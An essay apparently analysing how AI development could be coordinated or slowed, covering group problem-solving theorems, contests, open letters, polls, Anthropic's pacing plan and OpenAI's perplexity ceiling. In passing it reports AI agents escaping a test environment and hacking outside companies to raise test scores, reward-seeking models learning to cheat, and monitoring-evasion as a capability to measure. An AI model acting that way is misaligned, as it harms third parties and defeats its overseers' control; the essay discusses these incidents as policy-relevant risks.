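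They began with a simulation that placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Simple programs then searched for high values, each following a rule made of three numbers. A program with the rule (1, 4, 11), for example, checks the points 1, 4 and 11 steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three points has one. When programs work as a group, the next one starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher value.

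When the rules could look up to 12 steps ahead, ten randomly chosen programs reached an average value of 94.5, while the ten programs that did best on their own reached 92.6 as a group. With up to 20 steps, the random group averaged 96.1 and the best programs 93.5. The best programs had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. In groups of twenty, the random group's lead was smaller, at 94.7 to 93.8.

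Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which has four main conditions:

- No problem solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No problem solver can find the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one problem solver can improve it.
- One problem solver is better on average than all the others.

Suppose someone draws a large number of problem solvers at random from a pool that meets these conditions, with repeats allowed, and forms a group from the best of them. The theorem shows that, for some group sizes, a separate random group of the same size will do better.

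The mathematician Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this is little more than a restatement of the conditions. Thompson imagines a pool of six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly select all six at least once, and by the third condition the six together can always reach the best solution. Choosing the best fifty results from 10,000 throws instead almost certainly gives fifty copies of the same top performer. By the second condition that solver sometimes fails, and the copies all get stuck in the same places.

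The random group does better because it includes everybody, while the able group consists of copies of a single member. No employer or government chooses advisers this way. Fifty human experts would be similar in some respects but wouldn't all make exactly the same mistake.

Thompson also found a gap in the proof. If two solutions are equally good, one problem solver might change the first into the second and another might change it back, without anyone getting closer to the best solution. Requiring every solution to have a different value closes the gap, but the theorem then applies to fewer problems.

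The simulation doesn't depend on copies, and Thompson got the same result when repeating it. But when Thompson tried groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random group. That is hard to explain if the random group succeeded because of its diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the work, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

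The theorem is even harder to apply to superintelligence, because it assumes that everyone measures value in the same way. Someone who fears a dictatorship and someone who fears losing control of AI would disagree about whether merging the leading AI companies makes a plan better, and each might undo the other's amendments.

Romaniega proved a rival theorem in which members can disagree like this, and the able group beats the diverse one. However, the theorem assumes that the able group never makes a solution worse and that the diverse group has a member who does. These assumptions build in the conclusion about as much as the original theorem's did.

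The criticism leaves a more modest claim intact, that someone who is stuck may get unstuck with help from a person who thinks differently. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that different tools can achieve more in combination than separately. That is a reason to let people revise each other's drafts, which a contest with sealed entries prevents. But revision isn't always better. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared picking the best of several independent solutions with having each person build on the last one's work. Which did better depended on the problem's complexity and on one aspect of the participants' skill.

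### What contests have produced

In January 2018 GoodAI, an AI company in Prague, asked the public how to keep an AI race from making developers neglect safety and from leaving the benefits to a few. According to the company's founder in *Solving the AI Race finalists* (Rosa, 2018), 194 people from 41 countries registered, but GoodAI received only 59 entries. Its staff read them all and gave the judges an anonymized shortlist.

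GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists five judging criteria: impact, feasibility, acceptance by those involved, integrity and novelty. Each judge separately scored the entries from 0 to 3 on each criterion before comparing scores, a sensible way to keep one person's mistake from influencing the others. Three top entries received $3,000 each and three runners-up $2,000.

The winning entries were of very different kinds. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified other people's solutions to the AI safety problem, and Ehrik Aldana offered a theory of when countries would coordinate. Among the runners-up, Gordon Worley proposed industry self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho a guild of AI engineers. The rules had invited analyses and frameworks as well as plans, which made judging harder because a classification and a plan for a guild have to be judged by different standards.

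On the assumptions above, and with the error of a single judge, the best of 59 entries would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. The judges still concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. GoodAI invited the winners to discuss their ideas at a conference in Prague, with panellists from Nvidia, the United Nations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. One judge also invited them to submit papers to a journal. Rosa wanted the next round to test how robust the solutions were.

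The New Shape Prize was much larger, though it wasn't specifically about AI. The Global Challenges Foundation offered $5 million for better ways to make global decisions about catastrophic risks. It received 2,702 entries from 122 countries, according to *Global Challenges Foundation*, a page by Common Home of Humanity, one of the finalists. Democracy Without Borders reported that the foundation narrowed these to about 60 semi-finalists and then 14 finalists.

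Three entries won awards, about one in 900, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists their titles. One proposed AI-supported global governance through "bottom-up deliberation", another proposed a partnership to help the UN "do itself out of a job", and the third concerned the emergence of global institutions. A proposal for a World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks, whose title comes closest to the problem of superintelligence, was shortlisted but didn't win.

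Under the same assumptions, the best of 2,702 entries would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The foundation attracted 46 times as many entries as GoodAI, which raised the expected score of the best entry by about 0.9 standard deviations. It also had to reject about 98% of its entries before the semi-final. If they included a brilliant but badly written plan, it was probably rejected at this stage.

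More than 200 people discussed the finalists' proposals in Stockholm in May 2018. The foundation had promised to promote the winners and help promising entrants develop their plans, and it invited applications for working groups to refine the best ideas. But it couldn't reorganise the UN, GoodAI couldn't make its competitors join a guild, and neither contest bound any government or AI company to do anything.

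Both contests also could only choose among plans from people who had the time and confidence to write a proposal without knowing whether they would be paid for it. GoodAI accepted entries only in English, an odd limitation for a contest about a race in which China is a main competitor.

### Asking the public

AI companies have an advantage over foundations because they can act on what people tell them. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

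In the same year, OpenAI began a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. In 2025, its collective alignment project asked about 1,000 people from around the world to judge chatbot answers. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act, and made some changes to it.

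These projects had more direct effects than either contest, but on a much smaller question. Participants helped decide how a chatbot should respond to people, and had no say in whether the companies should build superintelligence or how fast. The companies chose the questions, decided which answers to accept, and could change their minds later. Nothing the participants decided applied to competitors.

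In its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project repeatedly asks people in dozens of countries what they want and fear from AI, including people whom an American sample leaves out. But the results are evidence about opinion rather than a finished plan, and no company or government has to follow them.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery and give them time to hear evidence and deliberate. The lottery reaches people who would never enter a contest for plans.

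In earlier work, Landemore used the Hong–Page theorem to defend democracy, arguing that adding an uninformed voice would at most delay a good conclusion because deliberation filters out bad reasoning. Romaniega replies that the theorem doesn't show this, because it assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse.

Romaniega is right about the theorem, but the case for an assembly doesn't depend on it. How much danger to accept in exchange for earlier medical cures is partly a question of values, and people who know how to train a model have no special right to answer it. An assembly is less suited to working out how inspectors could detect a hidden data centre, so it could set the aims and ask specialists for the details. Independence would protect it from pressure but leave it without power to enforce its decision.

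Other organisers have hand-picked their participants. In January 2026 about 90 political and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel for a conference so secret that they didn't know who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) describes a group that included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, and supporters of both Bernie Sanders and Trump. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, published the result as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has five guidelines. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, presents the declaration as a set of shared principles from across the political spectrum.

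That is a wide range of opinion for American politics, and agreement among such people may impress politicians more than a cleverer plan from a single camp. But shared principles leave most of the details open, and the declaration didn't bind any government or AI company. By September the institute also listed a Pro-Human Assembly 2026 among its projects. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the institute's president was still asking governments for binding measures, including licences for AI companies and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

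### More proposers or more people who can act alone

Inviting 1,000 people to write plans doesn't enable any of them to build superintelligence, and the judges can reject bad plans. But if 1,000 groups could each build superintelligence without anyone's permission, one bad decision might be enough to cause a disaster.

Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They imagine several actors who care only about the common good. Each can take a step that affects everyone, and does so if it thinks the step would do more good than harm. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one actor wrongly judges it beneficial. This danger exists even without the competition that made developers reckless in the race models.

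Let p be the chance that one actor wrongly goes ahead, and n the number of actors. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one actor makes the mistake is 5% with five actors and 39% with 50. Repeating the decision raises the risk in the same way. If five actors each face it once a year for ten years, with a 1% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one mistake is also 39%.

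Actors who rely on the same evidence may share their mistakes, in which case adding more actors raises the total risk more slowly. But p could also be much higher than 1%. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a step would do moderate harm, and the typical error in judging it is as large as the harm. Each actor then has a 16% chance of thinking the step beneficial, and with four actors the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

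They illustrate this with the rabbits of Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two brought from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and everyone else's caution did not prevent it.

Proposals that contain dangerous information can increase the number of people able to act alone. If a plan describes in detail how to automate AI research so that regulators know what to forbid, anyone who wants to try it can use the same description. Organisers can keep an open invitation safe by screening out such details before publication. A plan to distribute the weights of a very capable model would, if carried out, enable far more people to act alone, and nobody could reverse the distribution.

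Actors can counter the curse by sharing what they know before deciding. If they can't, each can demand stronger evidence than it would if it were the only actor, in case it is simply the most optimistic. They can also decide as a group. Suppose five actors each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly favouring a step, and all agree to obey a majority vote. At least three must then be wrong at once for the group to make a mistake, which cuts the risk from about 5% to about one in 100,000. The vote offers no protection if one of them will go ahead whatever the result.

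A rule that requires everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken actor can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If 20 countries each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Majority voting guards against both kinds of mistake, but a country that loses the vote has to accept the result.

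The result of a vote also depends on who gets to vote. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, most of the other officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it, though the American public might have voted for it. Similarly, a vote among the companies able to build superintelligence would leave out nearly everyone the technology would affect.

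Some people think that acting alone does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against their view. For instance, if Galileo had followed their advice to conform, he would have given up his astronomy. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, that past societies may have been so conformist that a bias towards acting alone was useful, and that humanity may have been lucky.

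The historical argument is stronger for ideas than for superintelligence. Astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, but others couldn't do the same for a developer who wrongly believed that a superintelligence was under control.

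## Do open letters and public opinion change what developers and governments do?

An open letter lets many people endorse one plan instead of each writing their own. It gives them no power over AI companies or governments, so it can work only by changing what people believe, including what they believe about each other.

### How a letter could help rivals slow down

Suppose five AI companies would each slow down if at least three of the other four did the same. All five are willing on those terms, but none knows that the others are, so each has to guess. If a company thinks that each rival independently has a chance q of slowing down, the chance that at least three of the four will is

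4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

If q is 50%, this comes to 31%, and a cautious company will probably keep racing. If q is 90%, it comes to 95%. The companies want the same things in both cases, and only their expectations of each other change.

Telling each company privately that the others are willing to slow down might not be enough. Company A would know that B is willing to slow down if three others do, but not whether B expects three others to do so. A public statement removes that doubt, because everyone can see it and see that everyone else has seen it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, which means that each party knows a fact, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that it knows, and so on.

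The companies could also make a conditional commitment, a pledge that binds nobody until enough of them have signed. In this example, it would take effect at the fourth signature, when each signer has three partners. Signing first is fairly safe because if only two others sign, all three can carry on as before. The pledge can still take effect if one company refuses, but not if two do.

Open letters and public opinion help if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would rather slow down as long as its rivals do too. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a company will keep racing even when it trusts its rivals to slow down, unless it faces a penalty, which a letter can't impose.

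### From the 2023 pause letter to calls for a ban

The best-known letters about advanced AI made very different requests.

| Date | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Researchers and executives, including Elon Musk |
| September 2025 | Governments should agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross | More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates |
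| October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Scientists and celebrities, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Branson |
| July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies |

None of the leading companies paused after the 2023 letter, and Musk launched a new competitor, xAI, a few months later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60% of people in a poll supported the pause. Later in 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and several governments then set up institutes to test it. Neither the declaration nor the institutes slowed developers down. The letter may have helped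 put the subject on governments' agenda, but so did the rapid spread of ChatGPT.

The two letters from 2025 have also had limited results so far. Governments have not agreed on red lines, with less than a month left before the deadline, and in late November 2026 the UN secretary-general was still calling for an international framework. The October statement has at least gained support from legislators. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. Neither had become law by early December.

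### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, people inside the AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option because "intense competitive pressure" discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

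An open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from that day, shows 267 anonymous signers. Because they withheld their names, their rivals could learn only that someone agreed with them.

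In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a rough count suggesting that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter at the time of the count. Employees of Musk's company were conspicuously missing, and none of the prominent signers on thezvi's list worked for a Chinese company. The letter therefore did little to reassure American companies about what their Chinese rivals would do.

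thezvi thinks careful wording attracted so many signers. The drafters asked for preparation instead of immediate action, wrote of "pacing" instead of a "pause", and left out the worst dangers. People with very different views could therefore sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, while Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought that survival depended on it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they didn't want a pause.

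Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, criticised the statement's vagueness, writing that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while some signers meant the end of humanity. Vague wording is a problem even for people who only want cooperation, because each signer learns less about what the others would accept. If the five companies in the example had all signed this statement, each would know that the others wanted to be able to slow down, but not what would make them do it.

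Employees' signatures are also weak evidence of what their employer will do. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different position on the day it appeared with his chief scientist's signature. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments.

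The statement's language soon spread. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that calls on companies to slow down now and offers a plan for how they and governments could do it. He described the plan's goal as "pacing the frontier" and linked those words to the employees' website. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and that Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

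It is harder to show that the statement changed anyone's mind. Amodei had signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The two companies had therefore influenced or anticipated the statement before it could influence them. It probably still helped by showing executives how many senior people at rival companies agreed, and by giving them a less alarming word than "pause".

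The US government has done a little of what the signers asked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei praises the White House for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House also announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September, but the vice president presented it as an alternative to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A hotline could help after an accident, but it doesn't give the two countries a way to limit the speed of development.

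### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults surveyed thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly. About a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly sampled panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

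In February, 63% of US adults already said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). That share hardly changed between the two polls, even though in that time OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside companies, the employees published their statement, and Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year.

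The polls aren't perfectly comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so a better comparison is unlikely to show a rise in that share. People may now care more about the issue, which these questions don't measure. But a change in majority opinion doesn't easily explain the companies' change of position.

The parties may have moved apart, however. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Different methods could explain part of the wider gap. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown could also have contributed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) attributes his opposition to the fear that China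 would gain an advantage. If Republicans were following Trump, politicians were changing public opinion instead of responding to it.

Voters who wanted slower AI also had no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. Politicians risk little by ignoring a majority that doesn't vote on the issue or can't tell which candidate agrees with it.

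Support might also fall once people learned the downsides of a slowdown. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but the choice was vague and mentioned only one possible downside. A real treaty might delay medical treatments. It might also reduce the value of people's pensions, since Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. None of these polls measured how such effects would change support, which researchers could do by describing the same treaty to randomly chosen groups and telling each group about a different downside.

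In a December 2025 experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices. The experiment did not include the cost of regulation.

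Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win than putting innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and the 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation could have been due to chance, although support for regulating AI in China was among the highest of the seven countries.

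The public is therefore least enthusiastic about international rules in the two countries whose agreement matters most. The experiment didn't ask about a treaty on superintelligence, though, so people there might still support one. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's decisions most obviously endanger others, and the same reasoning might apply to superintelligence. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to disagree with their government's approach. Their government doesn't need to win elections to make or refuse an agreement.

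### Why companies began to talk about slowing down

Several things besides letters and polls could explain why leading companies embraced pacing in 2026, and faster AI progress fits the order of events best. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for new models, months before the employees' statement. When Anthropic called in June for a way to pause, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

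Amodei's first reason for slowing down is faster progress. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Studying those models to make later systems safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Someone who accepts this argument could reject the 2023 letter and sign the 2026 one without having been persuaded by either.

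On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to improve their scores on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. Amodei gives the incident as the second reason for slowing down. It came too late to explain Anthropic's announcement in June, but it probably explains much of the alarm at OpenAI and the number of people willing to sign a week later.

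The approaching midterm elections probably affected politicians more than companies. Data centres had become an issue in major races, and an Anthropic employee's public resignation in early September added to anger in Congress. The White House announced its accord with the industry about five weeks before the vote. The companies had begun calling for a way to slow down in June, well before that anger.

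Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to test, because a chief executive could make the same proposal out of fear of catastrophe or fear of competition. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the companies already in the lead, and Amodei argues that developers could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage.

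Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a company's motives than endorsements. OpenAI probably sacrificed something when it paused training, and in August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But in November both Anthropic and OpenAI released more capable models, two months after their leaders had called for a slower pace. Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast, so outsiders can't easily tell whether either company is holding back.

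## Can AI companies agree to limit themselves?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies said within nine hours of each other that development should slow down, but none of them had yet accepted a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed different limits, and six companies have signed an accord at the White House that sets no limits.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out first that day. It proposes three steps, which companies and governments wouldn't have to take strictly in order.

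Each frontier company could let a team of outside evaluators work inside it. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its models, including those still in training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI did the same within days.

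Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China's, to the extent that they could verify the other side's compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He isn't asking anyone to stop training models. For example, a developer might have to wait until outside evaluators were satisfied with a new model before letting it design its successor.

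He wants to slow down now because AI progress has sped up and AI agents have attacked outside systems during tests. He believes an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared, and Altman followed 90 minutes later. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was right but the details needed "working through". Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

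David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was unimpressed and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newcomers.

Even a company that sincerely wants to slow down would fail Sacks's test if it will only do so alongside its rivals. It is reasonable to judge companies by what they do, but a company that won't slow down alone may still prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

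### How far a lead lets a company slow down

Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by themselves, their pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian rivals. If they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

Suppose a company is eight months ahead, so its rival needs eight months to get to where the company is now. The company halves its speed and the rival carries on as before. Each month the rival gains half a month, so it catches up after 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 months. If L is the lead in months and s is the company's speed as a fraction of its rival's, the time until the rival catches up is

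L ÷ (1 − s)

For a lead of eight months:

| Company's speed | Months until the rival catches up | Months of normal progress the company makes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32 | 24 |
| 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 0% (a full stop) | 8 | 0 |

In every row, the company ends up eight months behind where it would have been at full speed, no matter how quickly it uses up its eight-month lead.

In the spring of 2026, American government testers estimated that DeepSeek trailed American companies by about eight months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the estimate is right, a Chinese company that didn't slow down would overtake the American companies before they gained even one extra year. Coordination among democracies therefore can't provide the time he wants unless China joins in or the American lead grows. He also wants to keep American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to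 China and could lengthen the lead by slowing Chinese developers.

The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If Chinese companies progress partly by copying American ones, they would slow down too, because there would be less to copy. But if their AI began to speed up their research, they would close the gap sooner. The lead is also uncertain, since outsiders can compare only released models.

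American companies have much smaller leads over each other than over China, so each has much less room to slow down alone. A company that is two weeks ahead and halves its speed loses its lead in four weeks. If they all slow down equally, none of them falls behind another, and they use up only their shared lead over China. This is a good argument for an agreement, even one that covers only American companies.

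### OpenAI's ceiling

Companies that agree to limit AI also have to agree on what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a kind of limit and a way to measure it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

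Unlike a speed limit, which lets AI reach any level eventually, a ceiling stops AI at a set level but lets companies hurry until they reach it. Once the leader gets there, it has to wait, as in the bottom row of the table, and every follower can catch up. Anyone worried about a decisive strategic advantage would welcome this, provided that the followers also stopped at the ceiling.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity and other tests to measure how close a model is to the ceiling. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions still are on text it hasn't seen before.

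Suppose that at three places in a text, a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, which is 4. The model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the model always gave the correct next token a probability of 1, its perplexity would be 1.

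Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. In this example the loss is about 1.39, and lower is better. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small drop in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what models can do.

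OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes that most other techniques in AI only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, loss measures the source of a model's abilities, and new tests don't have to replace it every time models master the old ones. A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer could get around a limit on compute by using it more efficiently, but a better model would still have a lower loss.

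Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross a first limit until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring what their models do. OpenAI hasn't said what number the limit should be, when it would start or who would enforce it. It has published its own past figures, even though they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In some of the race models, rivals speed up when they have that kind of information.

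### What perplexity would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing its data, and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

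The most obvious is that it ignores everything after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, for example when it solves a programming problem. This can make the model far more capable without changing the loss of the pretrained model it started from. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

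| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretraining has already created, but a model still becomes more dangerous when its developer brings those abilities out.

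Developers could also manipulate the loss, which Kaplan points out depends on how they set up the training and on the format of the test. A company near the limit might, for instance, train its next model on less code. The model would then predict code worse and stay within the limit, while improving at other things. Each company also tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic isn't equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI, and only the trends are comparable.

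Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He has a point, because a system that learns from rewards can learn to cheat to get them. OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their scores on a test when they broke into other companies in July.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. On that estimate, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading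 closed models. It might also change if companies could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into other methods.

Halving the speed would give safety researchers about twice as long to study each generation of models. But the Rupture Brief reports that Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* that companies "must establish a stopping point". A limit on perplexity alone wouldn't establish one.

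The two companies disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests. Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

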